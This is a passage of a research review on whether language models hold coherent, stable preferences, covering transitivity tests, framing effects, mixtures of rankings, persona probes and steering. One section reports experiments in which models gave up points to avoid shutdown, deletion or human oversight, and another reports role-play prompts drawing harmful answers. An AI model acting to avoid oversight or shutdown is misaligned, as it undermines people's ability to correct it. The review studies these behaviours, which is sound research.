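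Direct accuracy follows model size more closely. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano ordered every pair correctly in 24 of the 100 ladders, Mini in 56 and Standard in 70. With reasoning, the numbers were 64, 79 and 85. Llama 3.1 8B ordered every pair correctly in 34 ladders and Ministral in 12. Larger models are better at recognising which of two similar outcomes is an improvement, but this doesn't reliably make them better at keeping the improvements in order when comparing them with unrelated outcomes.

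The scoring problems make the exact percentages doubtful and Opus 4.6's lead hard to interpret, but the main challenge to the 2025 trend remains. GPT-5.4 Standard is almost perfect in direct comparisons, yet its curves fail about as often as those of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, even with reasoning. Its choices can evidently follow a broad upward trend without keeping a consistent order at a finer scale.

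### Some subjects are harder than others

Scores vary widely by subject. For life and species, the average across models is 68% without reasoning and 89% with it. The averages are 40% and 43% for religion, and 38% and 39% for personal freedom. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passes every curve about life and species but only 47% of those about religion. Reasoning raises GPT-5.4 Standard's score from 56% to 90% for life and species, but only from 7% to 10% for religion.

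Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, which are sharper about religion and freedom than about saving lives. They argue that simple noise would affect all subjects equally. But noise matters most when two outcomes have similar value, so a subject whose outcomes are close in value to the comparison statements would have more falls from noise alone.

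The samples are also tiny. Religion has only one ladder, personal freedom has three, and life and species has four, compared with 29 for US politics. One awkwardly worded step could explain the religion result in every model. The finding that personal freedom differs from life and species is a little more secure, but a claim about contested values would need many more ladders.

### What happens as a cost grows?

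Another way to make an option worse is to attach a penalty and increase it. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gave eight models a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, and told them to maximise their points. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 also led to reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or a chance of deletion, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned free time. The models played each version 50 times at each of the 11 levels. None of the consequences was real, so the choices are stated preferences.

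A model that weighs points against shutdown should choose 3 while the shutdown is short and stop choosing it beyond some length. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the choices, where P is the probability of choosing 3:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × level

The switching point, −β₀/β₁, is the level at which P is 50%. For GPT-4o and human oversight, β₁ is −0.57 and the switching point is 7.34. The fitted probability of choosing 3 therefore falls from over 98% at level 0 to 18% at level 10.

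Eight models and six versions give 48 combinations. The level had a statistically significant effect in 23 of them, but Mikaelson and colleagues classify only 5 as coherent. The model's choices changed gradually in one of those 5 and switched at a threshold in the other 4.

| Model | Versions with a significant effect | Versions classed as coherent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 6 of 6 | 1 |
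| GPT-5 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 of 6 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 of 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 6 | 2 |

The three oldest models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, responded to the level in 1 of 18 combinations, while the five newer models did so in 22 of 30. This is consistent with a link to capability, but the newer models show no clear trend. GPT-5 responded in fewer versions than GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4.1 responded only to possible deletion.

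A model may have coherent preferences even if its choices don't change when an option is made better or worse. Flat curves pass Ajayi and colleagues' test, but here they are classed as showing no trade-off. In 14 of the 26 combinations in that class, the model's choices didn't change at all between levels. A model that always takes three points is following its instructions, and its choices fit a simple ranking in which more points are better at every level.

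The coherent class also excludes some large and mostly orderly effects. GPT-4o's response to restricted capabilities has an effect size (Cohen's d) of 3.43, close to the 3.83 for the study's one gradual trade-off, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's response still counts as "weak" because the classification requires choices to move in one direction at every level. With 50 answers per level, chance alone could break that rule. Gemini's trade-off also comes from the version about restricted capabilities, where the prompt mistakenly describes the ends of the scale as no shutdown and the longest shutdown imaginable.

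Some responses are incoherent under any interpretation. In the shutdown version, the fitted curve gives GPT-4o only about a 10% chance of choosing 3 at level 0, where there is no shutdown. It usually gave up a point even though there was no shutdown to avoid, which suggests that the mention of shutdown mattered more than the length of the shutdown.

Mikaelson and colleagues also told the models that it was the final round, to test whether they were avoiding outcomes such as oversight and restricted capabilities only to earn more points later. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed. GPT-4o's switching point for oversight fell from 7.34 to 3.82, even though oversight could no longer affect future rounds. For GPT-5, the effect of restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as partial support for the strategic explanation. But β₁ only changed from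 −0.20 to −0.16, and this experiment had ten answers per level, so the smaller sample could explain the loss of significance.

### A single change of mind

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, use a fairer rule for rising stakes, under which a model may keep its decision or reverse it once, but may not go back and forth. They tested nine frontier models as agents in three simulated dilemmas. In one, an agent that monitors a chemical plant must decide whether to violate its instructions in order to stop a leak. The harm has five levels, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a nature reserve and a nearby school. In another, the agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer as the price rises to half the customer's monthly pension.

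Each level has 500 answers, spread over five wordings, so chance affects the results much less than in the game with points. Libert and colleagues combine this rule with three others, on sensitivity to wording, near coin-flip decisions and choices that everyone involved would reject. No model met the combined standard in all three dilemmas, and success in one dilemma did not predict success in another.

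## Do preferences survive changes of wording, format and surrounding text?

Rewording a question without changing the outcomes it describes should not change a model's preferences. If a ranking changes with the phrasing, the model may have a coherent ranking for each phrasing but no single ranking across them. Models mostly keep their preferences when researchers paraphrase or translate a question, but often change them when the question describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, or when it offers a neutral answer. There is little good evidence that more capable models change their preferences less.

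### The 2025 study's own checks

Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questionnaire with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini under five kinds of change:

- They translated it into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- They altered the capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- They rephrased the question, for example from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?"
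- They replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2".
- They put the question after a long software log in which the model had to fix a bug.

They then calculated the correlation between the fitted utilities from each pair of versions, and reported high correlations for both models under every kind of change. This suggests the utilities aren't just a product of one particular prompt. But both models come from OpenAI and neither is especially weak, so we can't tell from these checks whether robustness rises with capability.

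A high correlation can also hide many reversals, because it depends mostly on outcomes with extreme utilities. Suppose a model's utilities are −3 for an asteroid impact, −0.2 for a mug, 0 for a kayak, 0.2 for a horse and 3 for a fall in poverty. If a change of wording swaps only the utilities of the mug and the horse, the correlation between the old and new utilities is 0.99, yet the model has reversed its preference in all three pairs of ordinary goods.

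The same thing can happen in a long list. If the utilities in both versions follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.99 means about 4.5% of pairs have changed order, or about 5,600 of the 124,750 pairs in the full questionnaire. At a correlation of 0.9, the share is about 14%. The percentage of close choices that flip would be more informative than the correlation.

The test with software logs has a similar problem. The researchers tracked the utilities of seven outcomes at ten points in the log and described the drift as minimal. For GPT-4o mini, the slopes ranged from −0.06 to 0.07. If these are changes per checkpoint, the outcomes with the highest and lowest slopes moved about 1.2 relative to each other over the whole log, which is enough to reverse many preferences on a scale from roughly −3 to 3. The log was also irrelevant to the choices, so the test checks whether distracting text shifts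 preferences. A log that bore on the options might have more effect.

The exchange rates between lives seem to be more fragile than the overall ranking. Mazeika told critics that the rates come out nearly identical when the experiment is rerun, but repeating the same wording is a much easier test than changing it. When a commenter reworded the question, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions.

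### Paraphrases and translations

An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), also found models fairly robust to paraphrase. It used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. It compared a model's answers across paraphrases, translations, related questions on one topic, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Its measure of inconsistency is 0 when the answers never change and about 0.46 when a model switches completely between two answers.

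Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the human participants, or more so, across paraphrases and within topics. On related questions about one topic, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model had an average inconsistency score of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for people. The model was far less consistent about euthanasia (about 0.4) than about women's rights (about 0). Later models similarly had more trouble ranking outcomes consistently on contested subjects.

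Moore and colleagues didn't test the effect of scale, because smaller models often failed to format their answers properly. They suggest that larger models may avoid some of the inconsistency others had found in small ones. They also found that base models were generally more consistent than their chat versions. This could be partly due to the measure, which compares probabilities. If a model's support for a policy drops from 55% to 45%, its majority answer changes but its inconsistency score is close to zero, so the measure favours models whose probabilities stay near even.

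*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares the effect of a paraphrase with that of changing a model's deployment setting. The paraphrase significantly affected choices in 10% of the tests, compared with 37% for the setting, and shifted rankings about a third as far as the setting did. The paper calls paraphrasing incidental noise by comparison. This understates its effect on how models ranked countries, which the paraphrase changed significantly in about a third of the cases tested.

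### Gains and losses

Some changes of wording matter much more. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 lives. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. Most people chose the certain programme. When the certain programme was instead described as one in which 400 people would die, most chose the gamble.

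In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models gave advice on high-stakes decisions. Their advice depended heavily on whether the options were described as gains or losses. Describing them as losses shifted the advice towards risk by an average of 0.363, and the average shift was the same when the researchers rewrote the scenarios in a conversational style.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports an even larger effect, in which a logically equivalent version of a prompt raised the share of answers choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. A model with one ranking of the two options could not produce both results, but the model may have interpreted the two wordings differently. For example, "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026)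 makes the general point that different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of failure if readers could legitimately understand the paraphrases differently.

Models may also be imitating an experiment described in their training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B on the disease problem with and without naming the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model chose the certain option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses. Without the name, it nearly always chose the certain option for both gains and losses. Naming the experiment had an even stronger effect in invented scenarios unrelated to medicine, so the model wasn't just repeating the textbook numbers. It may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show, in which case a model with more knowledge of psychology could look less coherent on this test.

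### Scales, formats and cultures

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked whether models have stable cultural values. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale in some versions and asked for the text of an answer instead of its number in others.

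Both changes significantly affected every model's answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data. That is a smaller shift than it may sound, because individuals within a country usually differ far more than country averages do. Still, reversing a scale shouldn't change a settled opinion at all.

Khan and colleagues also had the models judge pairs of job application letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter to express two opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Changing the rating scale between four, five and six points made little difference (effect sizes of 0.03 to 0.09). Asking the models to explain their reasoning before rating had effects of up to 0.77, and changing the role they played had effects of up to 0.37. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the researchers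 used different formulas for some of them. Asking for reasoning is also more than a change of format, since reasoning can change a model's judgment.

Their second test was whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. The models answered a 24-question survey on behalf of 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by the answers. Groups based on one or two of the six dimensions matched the groups based on all six little better than chance. But the same was true of the human survey data, so this result reflects culture more than any incoherence in the models.

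The last test was whether a prompt could make a model answer like people from a particular country. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. An optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the distance probably arises because each country's results pool many respondents, which brings countries close together, while a model picks a single answer to each question. The large improvement also suggests that the first prompt was poor. All five models were among the leaders of their time, so the study can't show whether any of these problems shrink with capability.

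### What if the model can decline to choose?

Khan and colleagues also re-examined Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. They asked it to compare the lives of people from 11 countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, and on a five-point scale with a neutral middle option. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but it answered "No preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale.

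They conclude that the hierarchy is largely a product of the forced choice. That may be right, but training could also have produced the neutral answer. Developers train assistants to be even-handed, and a model could say that all lives count equally yet still favor one side whenever it had to choose. Even a consistent lean might only be a way of breaking ties, like always picking the first of two identical cans on a shelf.

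The exchange rates are harder to explain as tie-breaking. A rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life implies that GPT-4o would save one Japanese person rather than nine Americans. A better test would offer the neutral answer when the numbers of lives are unequal. A model that valued everyone equally should then choose the nine Americans rather than answer "No preference".

Neutral answers are also common on other subjects. In *Mind the Gap*, 24 models compared 16 general values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and could answer "Equal" or "Depends". Their share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so even the most decisive model's ranking was based on only about 62 clear choices. Qwen3 8B mostly answered "Depends", while Gemma 3 4B answered "Equal" about 70% of the time. "Depends" could reflect a preferential gap or a question too vague to answer.

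Many of the firm answers in forced-choice studies may therefore be about options the model ranks equally or doesn't rank at all. That wouldn't make its preferences cyclic, because its preferences over the other pairs can still be transitive.

### From principles to particular cases

A model may also endorse a general principle and then choose against it in a particular case. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 questions about principles, with ten paraphrases and a set of concrete scenarios for each. They measured the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often its choices in the scenarios followed it. If a model endorsed a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but followed it in half the scenarios, the difference would be 0.4.

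The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both are large, since two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 differ by 0.333 on average. By this measure, the researchers could infer very little about the choices from the stated principles. They had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions. The two remaining models are too few, and too similar in capability, to show a trend.

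Some of the examples are real conflicts. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car away from five pedestrians when this would kill one other person. It refused to swerve when this would kill two people. A strict utilitarian would still swerve, although the general question only asked about sacrificing one life.

Other examples don't test the model's own preferences. In one, GPT-4.1 said yes to a general question about whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is a question of fact about people. It then chose the more attractive partner when playing a man called Peter, but the richer one when playing a woman called Kate. These choices are good evidence of a gender stereotype, but not that the model contradicted its own values.

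Gu and colleagues asked each question in a new conversation, because models tend to stick to their earlier answers within the same conversation. Preferences may therefore look more coherent within one conversation than across several. For an agent working on a long task, coherence within the conversation could matter as much as the answers it gives in a new one.

### Two ways to ask for a price

These studies test whether a model gives the same answer when a question is worded differently. A utility function also implies exact relations between answers to different questions. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested some of these relations in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Inconsistent answers show how much a model's answers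 can depend on how the questions are asked, but they don't show that the model's own preferences are incoherent, because the answers are judgments about someone else.

In one kind of question, the model was asked for the most a person would pay for an item. In another, it was shown two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the flights cost $300 and $350. The person gains $100 from the first and $150 from the second, so the second price would have to rise by $50 to make them indifferent. If the model answers $20 when asked directly, the two results differ by $30, or about 9% of the flights' average price.

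The researchers asked each question 15 times and found the dollar values that best fit the average answers, without assuming which features make an item valuable. The table shows the remaining error as a percentage of price, how often the two methods significantly disagreed in 48 comparisons, and how often they clearly favoured different offers.

| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Methods disagree | Preference reverses |
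|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

No model's answers fitted a single utility function across all the tests. However, the preferred offer rarely differed between the two methods, so the order of the options changed much less than the dollar amounts did. This matters for the 2025 findings about lotteries and exchange rates, which depend on the sizes of utilities as well as their order.

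The three proprietary models, which are probably the most capable, have the smallest errors for apartments and hotels, but not for flights. They don't do better in the last two columns, where Qwen looks best or ties for best. Random variation increases the error but also makes a disagreement between the two methods harder to detect. Qwen's low rate of disagreement is therefore not good evidence of consistency, and its large error for hotels may exaggerate its inconsistency. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people's answers about prices also depend on how the question is asked.

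### Are more capable models steadier?

The clearest sign that larger models are steadier comes from comparing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) measured the gap in how often models made the safe choice under two different wordings, then repeated the measurement with paraphrased scenarios. When models could open cards with further information, GPT-4o's gap varied by 12 percentage points or less between paraphrases, while GPT-4o mini's varied by 35 to 48. Without the cards, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A larger model may be steadier under some conditions, but a single pair of models can't establish a trend.

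An older result, which measured task performance rather than preferences, points the other way. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Cao and colleagues found the standard deviation of Llama 2's scores across differently worded prompts rose from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion, even though the average score improved. The models are now very old, but the result shows that a model can get better at a task without becoming less sensitive to its wording.

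*Mind the Gap* correlates 16 models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, with how closely each model's ranking of general values matched its choices in concrete dilemmas. The correlation was −0.2 when the questions about general values and the dilemmas both forced a choice, 0.58 (p = 0.02) when only the questions about general values allowed neutral answers, and −0.04 when both allowed them.

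The positive result may mean that more capable models are better at recognising which of their preferences are firm. But if the three versions of the test were independent, there would be about a 6% chance of at least one reaching p = 0.02 by luck. A trend that appears under only one of three methods is also weak evidence for a general link between capability and coherence.

Current models mostly keep the same preferences when a question is translated, paraphrased or given new labels, at least when the outcomes differ greatly in value. Their preferences are much less consistent when a question turns gains into losses, lets the model decline to choose, or replaces a general principle with a particular case. The strength of a preference also changes more easily than its direction.

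## Does a model hold one set of preferences or several?

A single ranking can fit a model's choices well even if many of its answers come from other rankings. Suppose a model answers from library > park > pool 60% of the time, from park > pool > library 20% of the time, and from pool > library > park 20% of the time. The library then beats the park 80% of the time, the park beats the pool 80% of the time, and the library beats the pool 60% of the time. A utility function that ranks library > park > pool could predict the majority answer for every pair, even though 40% of the answers come from the other two rankings.

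If the three rankings have equal shares, the majority answers form the cycle described earlier. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same cycle in voting in 1785. The cycle disappears once one ranking supplies more than half the answers, because it then determines the majority on every pair. A model could therefore lose its majority cycles and still have three rankings.

How often the model chooses each option can still reveal the mixture. If a model with one utility function and the same variance for every outcome chose the library over the park 80% of the time, and the park over the pool 80% of the time, it would choose the library over the pool about 95% of the time. The model in the example does so only 60% of the time.

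### Looking for more than one ranking

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* uses this clue by testing for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, x beats z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The 60–20–20 mixture falls short by 0.2, because the last rate should be at least 80% but is 60%.

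The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items and covered all 1,225 pairs, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. In nearly every combination of model and task, the shortfalls were larger than chance would produce if each model had a single ranking. They persisted when the researchers held the prompt and the order fixed.

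The researchers conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain the results, but this follows only if the noise is the same for every option. The 2025 study's utility functions allow unequal noise, which can produce such shortfalls even if the ranking doesn't change. Some of the choices are harder to explain this way because they form a cycle, which no set of mean utilities allows. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

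The researchers' alternative is a mixture of up to five rankings. For each answer, the model picks ranking k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses according to the scores θₖ in that ranking:

P(x ≻ y) = Σ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × S(θₖ(x) − θₖ(y))]

Here S(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns a difference in scores, d, into a probability. If x is ahead by 2 points in a ranking and αₖ is 0.2, x wins with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.80.

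To check that the extra rankings weren't fitting noise, the researchers hid all the answers to a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest, repeating this for each fifth. The mixture usually predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single ranking. The gain was largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

The table shows the effective number of rankings, which takes their shares into account. Three equally common rankings count as 3, and the 60–20–20 mixture counts as about 2.6. Asterisks mark estimates from fits that did not converge well.

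| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The researchers don't test whether the number of rankings changes with capability, and the table shows no clear pattern. From Gemma 3 12B to the newer, larger Gemma 4 31B, the number of rankings falls for moral dilemmas but rises for jokes. From Qwen 2.5 14B to Qwen 3.6 35B, it falls in three tasks and barely changes for moral dilemmas.

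The shortfalls themselves look more like the 2025 trend. For both jokes and cities, the three largest models have the three smallest average shortfalls beyond what chance would produce. The pattern is weaker for moral dilemmas, where Qwen 3.6 35B does worse than most of the smaller models.

### Are these really separate rankings?

The mixture model uses only the total number of wins for each pair. These totals don't show which answers came from the same ranking, so the results can't confirm that the language model switches between complete rankings. Other processes, such as weighing age in some comparisons and profession in others, could produce the same totals. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from correlated noise.

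DeepSeek-R1 14B also seems to use about three rankings on a factual task, ordering cities by population. Denver comes third in two of these rankings and 41st in the most common one. This reflects confusion about Denver rather than a conflict of values, and similar confusion could account for some of the rankings in the other tasks.

Gemma 4 31B also counts against the explanation. According to the mixture model, it has a single ranking for moral dilemmas, but it still violates strong stochastic transitivity more than expected by chance. The study provides good evidence that one utility function with uniform noise misses some of the structure in models' choices, but weaker evidence that this structure consists of several complete value systems.

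### One network, many characters

A language model can produce several preference rankings on request. In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician, gave it forced-choice questions, and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for the simulated Donald Trump.

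Two sets of very noisy answers could not correlate at 0.98, so the network must have answered quite consistently, at least when playing Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. It may only have been predicting what each politician would choose, but its default answers may likewise be predictions of what a helpful assistant would choose. A coherence score therefore describes a network in a particular role.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, investigated what these roles share inside the network. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, ordinary chat requests and harmful requests. They fitted utilities to the choices and trained a linear probe to estimate each task's utility from the model's activations. On new tasks, the estimates correlated with the fitted utilities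 at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

Another experiment compared seven personas in Gemma: the default assistant and six characters described in prompts, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist. Correlations between the personas' utilities ranged from −0.27 to 0.51. The sadist's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, which indicates a slight tendency to prefer different tasks.

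The estimates of the probe trained on the assistant correlated with the sadist's utilities at 0.24. If the probe had detected only what the assistant likes, the correlation should have been about −0.15. The network seems to use some of the same activations to represent a task as good for whichever character it is playing. In all 42 cases where a probe was trained on one persona and tested on another, it did better than the similarity of the two personas' utilities would predict.

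The overlap is only partial, though. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the sadist's utilities. Across pairs of the six prompted personas, the probe's estimates had an average correlation of 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on, but only 0.43 with those of the persona it was tested on.

Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this information when it chooses, which the probes in the 2025 study could not show. They added the activation-space direction learned by the assistant's probe while Gemma processed one task and subtracted it while Gemma processed the other. Changing from the strongest steering against a task to the strongest steering toward it raised the chance of Gemma choosing that task from about 5% to 95%, averaged over the six prompted characters. In the default persona, a random direction of the same size had no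 effect.

This intervention could make the sadist choose harmless tasks, so it did more than make Gemma follow its persona prompt. In open-ended replies, the same intervention made the sadist more malicious but did not measurably affect the assistant's malice. The personas seem to share part of a mechanism for valuing things but value different things.

Some writers suspect that a single underlying agent plays every persona. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common pull towards the assistant's preferences, but found that the leftover part of the probes' estimates resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's. This is evidence against a hidden assistant beneath the other personas, but weaker evidence against a hidden agent in general, because the test could only detect preferences similar to those of the seven personas.

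The results for Qwen give less support to a shared mechanism. Steering had no comparable effect on its choices. When the researchers used further training rather than a prompt to give Qwen a sadistic persona, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. The researchers suggest that a smaller network may have to fit its personas into a shared space, while a larger one can keep them apart. If so, greater scale would make the network as a whole less unified, even if its default persona became more coherent. But Qwen and Gemma also differ in architecture, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

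### How firmly does the default persona hold?

A model that can play many characters may still have stable preferences in practice if it rarely leaves its default character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how close a model stays to that default. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled an assistant, with consultants and reviewers near one end and ghosts and bards near the other. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the direction from the average role to the model's default.

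They then ran conversations of up to 15 turns between each model and a simulated user, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed near their default when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the position of each reply.

Models deliberately prompted to take on a role likely to comply with harmful requests gave harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same requests without the role. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to their default persona.

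The study measured activations and harmful answers, not rankings, so it doesn't show how much a model's preferences change as it drifts. It does suggest the 2025 questionnaire tested models under favourable conditions. Each question was short, well defined and asked in a new conversation. Even the robustness check with long contexts used software logs, and coding is one of the subjects in which Lu and colleagues found little drift. Repeating the questionnaire after a long emotional conversation would be a more demanding test.

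### A more unified model or a steadier persona?

The 2025 trend has at least two possible explanations. The network may become more unified as capability rises, so that one set of preferences determines more of its behavior. Or developers may give their more capable models better post-training, which fixes one persona more firmly without reducing the network's ability to play others. The second explanation would also account for why models from different companies have similar utilities.

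The simulated politicians rule out the extreme version of the unified-network explanation, in which a capable model has only one ranking. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the more capable open models in the 2025 study, readily adopted conflicting rankings. But a milder version remains possible, because the politicians' rankings might differ even more in a less capable model.

Lu and colleagues also show that a persona can become steadier without any gain in capability. They prevented the activations of Qwen and Llama from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis. This cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60%, with almost no change in the models' scores on four benchmarks. Developers could presumably achieve something similar through training. If they did this more thoroughly in their best models, coherence would rise with MMLU scores even if capability didn't cause the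 rise.

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions can help separate the explanations. The axis is partly present before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the same role-played text through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, they found nearly the same differences between roles as in the post-trained version. Steering the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the assistant end of the axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant largely from characters the network had already learned. This supports the persona explanation, but neither experiment measured how coherent the characters' preferences are.

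Direct evidence on preferences is mixed. The earlier comparisons of GLM-4.5 and of Llama models choosing between gambles fit the persona explanation, but Moore and colleagues' comparison is evidence against it. Scoring problems weaken both the GLM-4.5 result and Moore and colleagues'.

Different post-training can also increase the apparent number of rankings. DeepSeek-R1 14B starts from the same pre-trained network as Qwen 2.5 14B but was later trained on examples of reasoning. Its effective number of rankings for moral dilemmas is 4.89, compared with 2.81 for Qwen, though the fit for Qwen was unreliable. If the difference is real, training a model to reason doesn't necessarily give it a single ranking.

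A better experiment would test the base and post-trained versions of several sizes of one model family and score them all by the probabilities they assign to the answers. It would test each version with and without a short description of a character to play. If larger base models were more coherent even without the description, post-training could not be the whole explanation. If they were more coherent only with it, the trend would reflect a growing ability to stay in character.

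## Do stated preferences predict what a model does in other tasks?

A model may rank outcomes the same way in every role and under every wording, yet never act on that ranking. Similarly, someone might always say that a neighboring town should build a library rather than a swimming pool, but have no motive to give time or money to the project. Forced-choice questionnaires measure rankings and don't test for motives, which are what worries about capable AI systems are mostly about.

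A model might act on a preference by choosing the option it prefers, advising a user to choose it, refusing requests that go against it, or working harder when the result would serve it. A model's questionnaire answers predict its advice and refusals on the same subject fairly well, but they predict its effort poorly. There is very little evidence on whether any of these links gets stronger as models become more capable.

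Even for an ideal agent, a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to predict effort. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of getting an outcome by d and has a cost of c. An expected utility maximiser makes the effort only if:

d × (U(outcome) − U(nothing)) > c

If an outcome is worth 2 units of utility more than nothing, and extra effort raises the chance of getting it by 5 percentage points, the effort is worthwhile only if its disutility is less than 0.1 units. A questionnaire about outcomes estimates differences in utility between them, but not how much effort raises the chance of getting one or how large the disutility of that effort is. An agent could therefore rank outcomes with perfect coherence and still not work for any of them.

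### A prize the model ranks highly

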